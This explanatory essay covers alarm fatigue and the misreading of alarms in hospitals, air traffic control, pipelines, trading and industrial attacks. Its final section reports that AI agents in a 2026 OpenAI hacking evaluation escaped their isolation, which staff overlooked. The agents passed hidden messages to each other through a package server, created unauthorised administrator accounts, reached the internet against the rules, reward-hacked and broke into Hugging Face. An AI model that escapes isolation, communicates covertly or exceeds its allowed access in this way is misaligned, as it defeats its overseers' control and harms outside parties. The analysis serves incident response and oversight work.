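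Bonafide and colleagues avoided the terms "true" and "false" because their meaning varies between studies, which can mislead readers. An alarm can be accurate and still require no action. In intensive care, 95 per cent of the heart-rate alarms measured the patient's heart rate correctly, but only 1 per cent were actionable, meaning they required treatment or advice from a colleague. Of all alarms about patients' condition, 12.9 per cent were actionable in intensive care and 1.0 per cent on the ward. Better sensors could have removed only some of the non-actionable alarms, since three-quarters of the intensive-care alarms were already accurate.

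The researchers then timed responses to alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room and were of a type that could signal a threat to life. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Nurses had answered 90 per cent by (minutes) |
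|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, nurses' median response time was ten times as long after the most alarms as after the fewest. On the ward, the median changed little and was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. After 80 or more alarms, the slowest tenth of responses took over an hour. A short median does not protect a patient whose real alarm gets one of the slowest responses.

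These figures are consistent with the cry-wolf effect but do not prove it. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also keep the nurse busy. A nurse who saw a restless child with a loose sensor ten minutes ago also has good reason not to hurry back, and the video does not show whether she is slow for that reason or because she has stopped caring about the alarm. The filming took place during the day on weekdays, and four of the nurses said they had responded faster because they knew about the cameras.

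The same hospital's researchers later filmed 38 nurses on a medical unit for 551 hours. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, they recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about 1 in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The researchers concluded that nurses used rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm signalled a threat to life.

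Tiredness also slowed the nurses, whose response times rose by 15 per cent for every hour of a shift. If those increases compound, a response takes about three times as long after eight hours. The researchers thought that years of exposure to useless alarms might matter more than exposure on the day. If so, comparing busy and quiet afternoons would understate the cry-wolf effect, because every nurse has already heard thousands of such alarms.

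### Air traffic controllers

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the same effect in air traffic control. They examined radar and alert data around 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that any of these were true, and the controllers did not respond more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), has slightly different counts (497 alerts from five facilities, 47 per cent of them false) but reaches the same conclusion. With only five facilities to compare, the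 study could have missed a modest cry-wolf effect.

The FAA commissioned an earlier study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of aircraft flying too low, using voice recordings and automation data. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the conflict alerts at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, or to 44 per cent at facilities nearer the airports. None of these cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for events such as aircraft coming closer together than its rules allow. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67 per cent of the time.

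That is reassuring up to a point. Even if the lower share applied everywhere, controllers left more than 260 conflict alerts unanswered. Zero errors in that many cases is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true error rate of about 1 in 90. At that rate, a system that produces alerts every day could have regular near misses.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts gave the controller no useful information. They wanted the FAA to make reducing these alerts a top priority, partly because so many could desensitise controllers. Wickens and colleagues, however, saw no need to change the alert software substantially. The teams disagree partly about what to count. An alert about a real conflict that the controller has already solved is correct according to the radar data but useless to the controller. The studies are also not fully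 independent, because Wickens commented on the FAA team's analyses.

Some systems perform far worse than the American ones. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over eleven months and classified 313 as false. That count does not show whether the controllers became slower to respond, but a system with almost no true alerts would be a harder test of the American finding.

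### Why the nurses slowed down and the controllers did not

The controllers' alerts were more often true than the nurses' alarms. If 28 to 58 per cent of the alerts were false, 42 to 72 per cent were true. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when only 39 per cent of alarms were true, so the controllers' behaviour was consistent with that result. The match is weaker if alerts are judged by usefulness, because the FAA team estimated that only 13 to 19 per cent of conflict alerts gave controllers anything they could use.

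Ruskin and colleagues attribute the controllers' good record to professionalism and constant engagement with the task. Professionalism cannot fully explain it, since nurses are professionals too, and those filmed in the 2015 study had a median of 4.8 years' experience. Training seems to help somewhat. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and to 46.9 per cent afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it, and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. More than half of the responses were still ineffective, so a manual is a weak remedy for frequent useless alarms. Controllers are not immune to unreliable alarms either, as Ruskin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which both false alarms and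 misses seriously harmed controllers' performance.

The danger of ignoring an alarm probably affects how quickly people respond, as the 1.2-minute response to lethal heart rhythms suggests. But it can hardly be the main difference between the two workplaces. A child on a ventilator may die if a nurse ignores a real alarm, yet nurses in intensive care still took a median of 16 minutes to respond after the heaviest runs of alarms. Being watched may also change behaviour, though the evidence is inconsistent. Nurses in a neonatal unit reported responding faster when parents were in the room, according to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, whereas nurses in a children's hospital responded faster when parents were away.

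Access to independent information explains more of the difference. A controller already watching the aircraft on radar can judge an alert at a glance, or act before it appears, while a nurse outside the room has to walk there to check whether an alarm is real. In the 2015 study, the hospital's text messages gave only the room number and the word "monitor". Manzey and colleagues deliberately created much the same contrast by giving one group of students a way to check alarms and another group none.

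In the air traffic data, controllers depended more on the system to point out conflicts that were hard to visualise from the radar picture, but they also complied less with its alerts about them. They seem to respond well to alerts mainly when they can see the problem for themselves, which is when they need the alert least. Training or the fear of a collision doesn't readily explain this pattern, because either should have kept them about as responsive when the conflict was hard to see. An alarm about the inner workings of a control program, such as the one at the water utility, concerns a problem that is especially hard to see.

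### People who supervise AI agents

None of these experiments involved a language model or an AI agent, so using their results to predict how people will supervise such systems is an extrapolation.

Suppose an AI agent must ask a person for approval before it runs certain commands. Each request works as an alarm, and nearly all of them concern harmless commands. If a reviewer gets 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about every five days. Checking each request for 30 seconds takes an hour and forty minutes a day. The results on workload suggest that a reviewer with other duties would soon start to decide based on how past requests turned out instead of checking each one.

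The cry-wolf effect would then speed up responses rather than delay them, as it does in a hospital. A nurse who stops believing an alarm leaves it unanswered, and the delay appears in the records. A reviewer who ignores a request leaves the agent waiting, so the easiest way to get rid of the request is to approve it. If the average approval time fell from 30 seconds to 3, a manager might think the reviewer had become more skilled when she had in fact stopped reading the requests.

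Suppose a language model sorts the alarms and hides those it classifies as false. In the earlier example, 95 of 10,094 alarms were true. If the model removes 90 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the true ones, about 1,090 alarms remain and validity rises from 0.9 to 8.3 per cent. The operator has far fewer alarms to check, which should improve compliance. But the model also hides about five real dangers in every million checks, in addition to the five that the original software missed. The operator would learn not to rely on the absence of alarms only if someone later discovered those dangers and told her.

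## Why do trained people mistake an attack or a software error for an ordinary fault?

Someone can answer an alarm promptly and still be wrong about its cause. The water utility's operator first suspected a bad sensor, and on most nights she would have been right, because sensors fail far more often than intruders break in or software malfunctions. Similarly, a pipeline with a problem often sets off several leak alarms, and 99 times out of 100 they are false, according to the safety expert Richard Kuprewicz in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. His figure is a rough estimate, but an operator who keeps seeing false alarms will learn to think of harmless causes first.

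Operators also draw on experience when they think of possible causes. An operator who has seen fifty worn sensors and no intrusions knows in detail what a worn sensor looks like, but has only a vague idea of what an intrusion would look like.

For these reasons, an ordinary fault is a sensible first guess. The guess leads to misattribution, a wrong judgement of the cause, when people keep it after the evidence contradicts it. It does the most damage when they also act on it in a way that makes the real problem worse.

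### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, while its owner, Enbridge, was finishing a planned shutdown. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), Enbridge did not discover the break for over 17 hours, and about 843,000 gallons of oil escaped. The company twice restarted the line and pumped more oil into it, which caused 81 per cent of the spill.

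The operators, in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, believed the problem was column separation, which happens when the pressure in a pipe drops so low that some of the liquid turns to vapour and leaves a gap. It is harmless, and operators normally fix it by pumping in more oil until the gap closes. A rupture also lowers the pressure and makes more oil enter the line than leave it, so the early readings fitted both explanations.

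| Time | What happened | Explanation in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July, 17:58 | The pipe breaks and alarms sound | Column separation |
| About 21:00 | Residents report a smell to the police | No news of the calls reaches the control room |
| 26 July, soon after 04:00 | First restart, lasting an hour | Column separation, which more pressure should cure |
| Soon after 07:00 | Second restart, lasting at least 45 minutes | Column separation |
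| Later that morning | A manager permits a third restart | Column separation, or a fault in the computer or instruments |
| 11:17 | An outsider phones to report oil | Rupture |

The first diagnosis was reasonable because a shutdown lowers the pressure, and Inside Climate News counted three column separations on the same line in the previous twelve months, the latest about a month earlier.

The failed restart should have changed the odds, which Kuprewicz's figure puts at 99 to 1 in favour of a harmless cause. If 1 column separation in 50 would persist through an hour of pumping, and a rupture always would, the odds after the first restart are about 2 to 1, or a one-in-three chance of a rupture. The second failure adds less evidence, because a column separation that persisted once may well persist again. If half of them did, the odds would then be about even. The 1 in 50 and the half are invented,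 but they show that column separation could have remained the more likely explanation for most of the night and still have been far too doubtful to justify more pumping.

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods studied this kind of persistence in *Fixation Errors* (1990). They described three patterns of fixation error, which is a failure to revise a diagnosis as new evidence arrives. In "this and nothing else", people stick to one explanation and repeat the same remedy. In "everything but that", they move between several explanations but never consider the right one. In "everything is OK", they see the signs of a problem and explain them away. The two restarts at Marshall look like the first pattern. By the morning, the discussion had moved towards the second, as a manager suggested that "something else" was going on, possibly with the computer or the instruments.

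24/7 Wall St.'s *Michigan Oil Spill Compounded by Poor Safety Procedures* (2012) reports that the manager considered a rupture but argued that somebody would notice and smell a real one. This assumes that people who smell oil would call the control room. Residents of Marshall had smelled it since the previous evening, but they called the local authorities. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) notes that many didn't know a pipeline ran near the town. The lack of calls to Enbridge was therefore very weak evidence that the pipe was sound.

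A newcomer can often break a fixation. At Marshall, any of three shifts could have supplied one, but the NTSB's chair noted that the misreading persisted through all three. Perhaps each shift passed on the diagnosis more clearly than its doubts. An incoming operator who hears "we have column separation on the line" has less reason to look for another cause than one who hears "the pressure won't come back and we think it's column separation."

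Enbridge already had a rule for this situation, adopted after the same mistake in March 1991. According to an NTSB summary quoted in The Tyee (2012), staff in the Edmonton control centre blamed alarms on column separation and instrument error, and pumped oil into a ruptured line at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, for more than an hour. Enbridge then set a ten-minute limit on running a line in such a state. At Marshall, the restarts lasted at least 105 minutes, according to Michigan Public (2012), and oil escaped during them at up to 6,500 gallons a minute. If the operators had stopped the first restart after ten minutes and not tried again, the spill would have been roughly 225,000 gallons, about a quarter of its actual size.

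The rule may have failed, despite its history, because Enbridge tolerated departures from procedure. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, found that the company did not follow its approved procedures, and the NTSB's report has a section on "tolerance for procedural deviance". The best-known account of how such tolerance grows is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and after each review they accepted the damage as part of normal flight. In January 1986 a seal failed, and the seven people aboard *Challenger* died.

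The same learning can happen with a time limit. If 1 persistent gap in 100 is really a rupture, an operator who overruns the limit ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harm. The overruns then look like evidence that the limit is too strict. Marshall differs from Vaughan's case in that Enbridge's staff overran a written limit, while Vaughan found that the people at NASA mostly followed their own procedures as their idea of acceptable damage shifted.

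### Removing the wrong code at Knight Capital

The operators at Marshall had hours to reconsider, but Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had only minutes on 1 August 2012. Its order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the market. Knight had just installed new code for this program, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of the eight servers and nobody had checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The staff believed that all eight had the new code.

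That server still had a function Knight had stopped using years before. The function was meant to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's large one, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count and never retested the function. When the new type of order reached this server, it triggered the old function, which kept sending orders without limit.

The first signs came at about 8:01 in the morning, an hour and a half before trading began. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error. According to the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them. Staff generally didn't review such emails when they arrived, according to Mondaq. This failure came at an earlier stage than the one at Marshall, because the emails looked like routine output and nobody had yet formed any theory of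 what was wrong.

In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares, according to the SEC's 2013 order. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the market was open. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. New orders then triggered the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew. Knight eventually lost more than 460 million dollars.

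Removing the latest change is a sensible habit, since software that fails just after an update usually fails because of it. Here the update was involved, but the fault was on the one server it had missed. Counting each server's orders would probably have shown that one server was behaving differently from the other seven, whereas a fault in the new code would have affected those seven. At Knight, as at Marshall, people chose a remedy that was safe only if their diagnosis was correct. The engineers could instead have switched off the whole router, which would have stopped the losses whichever explanation was right.

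### A safety system that tripped for no reason

Intruders wrote the malicious software Triton to tamper with the equipment that shuts down a dangerous industrial process. They used it in 2017 against Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders had entered the company's office network by May. Around 29 May, they used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation.

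On 2 June, the intruders accidentally shut down one safety controller, the small computer that decides when to stop the process, and production halted. Engineers judged that the cause was mechanical and restarted the plant after seven days. The intruders kept their access and tested their programs several more times. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down again. This time the company looked for an intruder, and the plant stayed closed for ten days. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the attack was not fully understood until November.

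Accounts of the June investigation conflict. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, blames Schneider Electric, which made the controllers. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), he says the firm collected logs, checked the machine and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. E&E News, which drew on interviews and unpublished documents, also reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests on site. Schneider told Dark Reading that it was not there. According to Schneider, the plant removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Removing the power had cleared their memory, and the laboratory found no fault in the components and returned them.

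Each side has a reputation to protect, and the public record does not settle which account is right. But if Schneider's is, its finding that the controller was in good order was a reason to keep investigating. The finding was reassuring about the controller, but it counted against the theory that the part had failed, and nobody could say why else it had stopped the refinery. The usual way of examining a suspect component had also destroyed the evidence of an attack.

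The plant's engineers were responsible for the controller, and they were used to looking for worn parts and bad connections. Other signs fell outside their work. Antivirus software had flagged Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, and someone was opening remote sessions from the office network to the engineering workstations. A security specialist would recognise both as signs of a break-in, but would not normally hear about a tripped controller. Phil Neray of the security firm CyberX told Dark Reading that nobody had clearly defined which team was responsible for the security controls. Each team therefore had a few odd facts that it could explain in terms of its own work.

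In August, the weekend shift at Petro Rabigh saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to E&E News, and the screens did not show what had happened inside the controllers. At Marshall, the instruments did show a real rupture, but a manager suspected they were wrong. Operators can dismiss any reading as an instrument error, so they need an independent measurement to test that explanation.

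Once six controllers were affected instead of one, the mechanical theory became much harder to believe, because six separate parts rarely wear out at the same moment. The engineers had to look for something the controllers had in common. That could still have been a power fault or a software error, until the unusual network traffic pointed to an intruder.

Identifying the intruders took far longer. Investigators first considered a malicious employee, then Iran, and in June 2021 American prosecutors charged a programmer at an institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Staff needed only to suspect an intrusion, not know who was responsible, to disconnect the plant's workstations.

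### Pilots under attack

In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm results when pilots mistake an attack for a fault, using 30 pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. Each pilot flew a route of about half an hour alone in a simulator, once for practice and then three times under attack, with the attacks always in the same order. The pilots knew the study concerned cyberattacks on aircraft, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when.

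The attacks used false radio signals, which many aircraft systems accept because they have no means of checking who sent them.

| System attacked | What the pilot met | What the 30 pilots did | Pilots who felt less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-proximity warning | A "pull up" alarm about 500 feet above the ground, just before landing | 20 abandoned the first landing; 12 eventually switched the system off | 14 |
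| Collision avoidance | Up to ten nearby aircraft that did not exist | 15 ended with it set to give warnings but no instructions, and 11 with it on standby; 4 left it fully on | 28 |
| Instrument landing | A radio beam leading to a point about 2 km too far along the runway | 26 abandoned the first landing; 4 corrected their height and landed | 19 |

Most pilots handled the attacks as they would have handled faults, and all of them kept the aircraft safe. Their training explains much of this. A pilot who distrusts the landing beam breaks off the approach, climbs, and comes back using another method. That response is safe whether the transmitter is broken or someone is imitating it. Eight pilots kept using the landing system's left-right guidance because they had worked out that only the height signal was wrong. Eleven avoided the system altogether, which didn't require them to know what was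 wrong with it.

The false beam was the hardest of the three to notice because it set off no alarm. It put the aircraft about 107 metres too high while the instruments looked normal. Pilots who abandoned the landing did so at 930 feet on average, little more than a minute before touchdown. A row of lights beside the runway, which shows white when an aircraft is too high, often revealed the attack. The lights do not depend on the radio beam, so falsifying the beam does not affect them. In thick cloud, however, a pilot might not see them until very late.

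The false aircraft caused more trouble. Pilots must obey the collision system's instructions, and on average they obeyed between four and five before turning it down. They had good evidence that the warnings were false. Several pilots noted that such instructions come about once a year at most in normal flying, and air traffic control could see no other aircraft. But this evidence did not show whether the cause was a fault or an attack. The difference mattered because switching off a device that gives false warnings is a reasonable response to a fault, but it may be exactly what an attacker wants, since it leaves the aircraft with less protection from real traffic. Unlike a broken part, an attacker can also choose when to act and move on to another system when the crew finds a way round the first problem.

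Smith and colleagues found that no checklist existed for spurious collision warnings and that pilots responded in very different ways. Two flew back to the airport they had left. Six made their own avoiding manoeuvres, which could have brought them closer to other aircraft.

None of the 30 flights ended unsafely, which is encouraging, but with so few pilots the true rate of unsafe outcomes for any one attack could still be almost 1 in 10, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The weather was good, and the simulated attackers wanted to disrupt flights rather than crash them. Volunteers for a study of cyberattacks are also more likely than a tired crew on a normal evening to suspect that something is wrong. On the other hand, they flew without a second pilot, and 8 of the 30 felt that the set-up limited them heavily. The study cannot show how often an unprepared crew would mistake an attack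 for a fault, but it suggests that the mistake need not be dangerous when the standard response is safe in both cases, unlike pumping more oil or restarting the refinery.

### When a fault looks like an attack

In Illinois in November 2011, officials made the opposite mistake and took an ordinary fault for an attack. A pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, and a repairman who checked the control system's logs found a login from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The state's terrorism and intelligence centre reported that hackers had stolen a password and destroyed the pump by switching it on and off. The report leaked, and newspapers called the incident the first known cyberattack to damage an American utility.

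The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He told *Wired* that he was on a family holiday in Russia in June when the utility asked him to look at some data, so he logged in. His user name appeared beside the Russian address in the log, but nobody phoned him before the centre sent out its report. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security later interviewed him and found no evidence of an intrusion.

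The analysts made this mistake for the same reasons that engineers at Petro Rabigh blamed a worn part. An intelligence centre looks for threats, and a Russian address fitted what its analysts already expected. They then connected the address with a pump that failed five months later, although pumps regularly burn out on their own. The error mattered less than a missed attack might have, because nobody was in danger while the agencies investigated. But it took up their time and may have made the next such report easier to dismiss.

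An incident at Oldsmar, Florida, remains in dispute. On 5 February 2021, an operator at the town's water plant saw the cursor moving on his screen and the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately changed it back. Three days later, the county sheriff announced that a hacker had tried to poison the water. The sheriff also said that the operator had noticed a remote session earlier that day but wasn't very concerned, because his supervisor often connected remotely.

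In 2023, two years after the incident, Oldsmar's former city manager, Al Braithwaite, called it a "non-event" and said that the employee had probably changed the setting himself by accident. The FBI stated that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused it. This doesn't prove that there was no intruder, and at a plant with shared passwords and poor logs, it might never be possible to prove it either way. The operator was right to correct the dangerous setting within moments, because he didn't need to know who had changed it.

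### The blackout that fitted neither guess

On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30 Spanish time, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Within hours, news outlets were reporting a statement, attributed to the Portuguese grid operator REN, that blamed extreme temperature changes and "induced atmospheric vibration". REN denied issuing it. Others suspected a cyberattack. Spain's grid operator announced the next day that it had found no intrusion into its control systems, but the government did not rule out an attack, and a judge opened an inquiry into computer sabotage.

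The Spanish government's report in June found no evidence of a cyberattack and attributed the blackout to a lack of capacity to control voltage. An expert panel convened by Europe's grid operators gave a similar account in October. Voltage in Spain rose until power plants disconnected to avoid damage. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and made more plants disconnect. The panel knew of no earlier European blackout that had followed this pattern.

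People had proposed two explanations they had heard before, but the real cause had no precedent in Europe, which makes this a public version of "everything but that". The cause left a clear record, because grid operators' time-stamped measurements from many places showed the voltage rising before the plants disconnected. An attack could in principle produce the same sequence, so the investigators needed separate evidence from the control systems to rule one out. The measurements took weeks to collect from dozens of companies, but engineers did not wait for them and had restored nearly all of Spain's supply by the next morning. That involved some risk, because an intruder still in the system could have brought the grid down again.

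### Judging these mistakes fairly

Important clues stand out to readers of an accident report because they know how it ended. The people on duty saw the same clues among many that meant nothing. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of the Triton attack that appeared before the August shutdown. It judged that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them, and that acting on these could have cut the time needed to understand the attack to less than ten days. The list is useful to other plants, but it shows little about how those signs looked to staff in June. If each of the 14 also appeared twice a month for harmless reasons, staff would have seen 84 harmless examples in ninety days.

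Accident reports are also a biased sample, because no federal agency writes a report when operators correctly diagnose column separation. The three earlier episodes on the Marshall line are known only because a rupture followed them. Accident reports can therefore show how a wrong diagnosis persists, but not how often first diagnoses are wrong.

A fairer test is whether someone could, with reasonable effort at the time, have made an observation that distinguished between the explanations. By that test, staff at the Illinois centre had little excuse, because the login carried the name of a man they could have phoned. Knight's engineers had more excuse, because although comparing the eight servers would have been informative, the firm was losing millions of dollars a minute and they already suspected a plausible cause. At Petro Rabigh, someone could have copied the controller's memory before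 cutting the power, but an engineer had little reason to think of it because no attack on a safety controller was publicly known at the time.

At Marshall, the operators could have called the emergency services along the route. Although the line is 293 miles long, the break was less than a mile from a pump station whose readings would probably have narrowed the search.

They could also have estimated in advance how large a gap the shutdown could have left, so that they would know when column separation stopped being a believable explanation. At the average rate for the two restarts, about 390,000 gallons escaped in the first hour, enough to fill about two miles of completely empty 30-inch pipe. The estimate might have been rough, given what the sensors could measure, but they would have made it before anyone had an hour of pumping to justify.

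## What happened to the alarms before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Unlike staff at Marshall and Petro Rabigh, who misjudged the cause of an alarm, OpenAI's staff correctly traced suspicious network activity to the company's own AI agents on 27 June 2026. The on-call staff then advised that the agents could keep running. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took another nine days to find out that they had done it.

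The agents that broke in were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether an AI model can find and exploit security weaknesses in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but in May agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory.

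OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, is the main source for what staff saw and did, but it often doesn't give their reasons.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they took it for | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team | Not stated | Not stated | Agents continue doing both in June |
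| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, in which a program tests many network connections to see which are open | Incident responders and on-call staff | Part of an ExploitGym evaluation | Advised that the run need not stop | Agents keep control of Artifactory for eight more days |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails and an alarm sounds | Incident responders | A break-in to Artifactory | Rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they had found | Evaluations resume on 7 July, and agents are back on the internet on 8 July |
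| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI | OpenAI | An attack on a company whose services it used | Asked on 17 July whether its own data was affected | Three more days pass before OpenAI suspects its agents |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity linked to Artifactory | Incident responders | Unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym evaluation | Began stopping the runs after five and a half hours | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

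OpenAI linked its agents to the attack 55 days after the sighting in May, 23 days after the alarm of 27 June and 15 days after the alarm of 5 July. A response could still have prevented the intrusion until it began on 11 July, which was 46, 14 and 6 days after the same three events. Even a response as slow as the one at the invented water utility, which took less than five hours, would have ended days before the intrusion if it had started after any of them.

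### What an internal team saw in May

In May, at about the time agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI reports this in one sentence, without identifying the team or saying whether it told anyone.

One possible explanation is that the team took this for ordinary cheating. AI developers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns credit for a task in an unintended way, such as by finding the answer online. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a common problem and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A research team that regularly deals with cheating might have recorded this as one more case to fix, much as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged seals. A security team would probably have been more concerned that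 the agents were using the internet without permission.

This may have been the most valuable of the early signals. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to the summary, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, and this model could read the notes that earlier models had left in Artifactory. A model that OpenAI describes in similar terms later carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

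OpenAI confirms that the agents that built a new message board in July had trained while the earlier one was available. It also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the main model. If staff had closed the earlier board in the 16 days between 26 May and 11 June, the new model would have had less opportunity to learn to communicate without authorisation. Stopping an evaluation on 27 June could not have undone that training.

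### A correct finding that staff judged harmless

On 27 June, responders linked the port sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The evaluation itself may have made the alarms seem less worrying, because agents told to practise hacking can be expected to sweep ports. If confined agents do this about as often as escaped ones, a port sweep is little evidence of an escape. But the evaluation did not explain the other findings. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate were communicating with each other and reaching machines through a service meant to supply software. Both facts were evidence that the isolation had already partly failed, whatever the agents were trying to do.

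The staff had therefore settled the attribution without establishing whether the agents were still confined. According to OpenAI, agents had created two administrator accounts in Artifactory on the evening of 26 June, the day before the alarm. Responders found an unauthorised account there on 5 July. A quick check of the administrator list on 27 June would probably have revealed it eight days earlier, and might have shown whether the agents were still confined.

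A pause would also have been easy to reverse. Suppose, using invented figures, that it would have wasted $50,000 of computing time but could have prevented $10 million of harm from an escape. By the cost rule described earlier, pausing is the better choice once the chance of an escape exceeds about 1 in 200. The responders' findings would have justified an estimate much higher than 1 in 200.

The advice is harder to judge without knowing what else the on-call staff were dealing with. OpenAI has not published how many alarms its evaluations set off, or how many port sweeps had turned out to be harmless. If staff had already traced fifty sweeps to hacking tests that month and found no damage, another would have looked routine. It was also a Saturday, and the alarms of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. The weekend timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI has not said how many people were on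 duty.

### A repair that left the cause in place

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory put it out of action. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day and had a rebuilt service running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. By then, the agents had had administrator access for nearly nine days. No one had interrupted them in response to the port sweep, but people responded quickly to the loss of a service that other work depended on.

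The responders found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over Artifactory. They took the old service offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could request. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the weakness to Artifactory's developer, JFrog.

It did not change the conditions that had led agents to misuse the server. Some of their tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to explore its environment and join the discussion. When evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents again had unsolvable tasks, plenty of time and a shared service they could reach.

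OpenAI lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory on 6 July, less than twelve hours after the rebuild. They would have been a sign that the behaviour had continued after the repair, but OpenAI does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

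The engineers at Petro Rabigh had likewise restarted a plant without being able to explain why it had stopped. OpenAI's responders understood more, because they knew how the server had failed and that agents were using it, but they did not know why the agents were behaving that way. They could have kept the evaluations suspended until someone explained it, though this would have delayed the tests.

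### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" during the July repair. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Willison lists deleting the messages among the July repairs. Somebody may have read them before they were deleted, or the rebuild may have removed them unread.

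This was a failure of communication, separate from the on-call staff's mistake. A leader who knew about the message board might have asked why isolated agents were cooperating and kept the evaluations suspended. But a leader told only that "an evaluation set off a port-sweep alarm and does not need to stop" would have had no reason to look further, even though that is an accurate summary of 27 June. The summary needed to include the message board as well as the conclusion, just as an incoming shift at Marshall needed to hear that the pressure would not come back.

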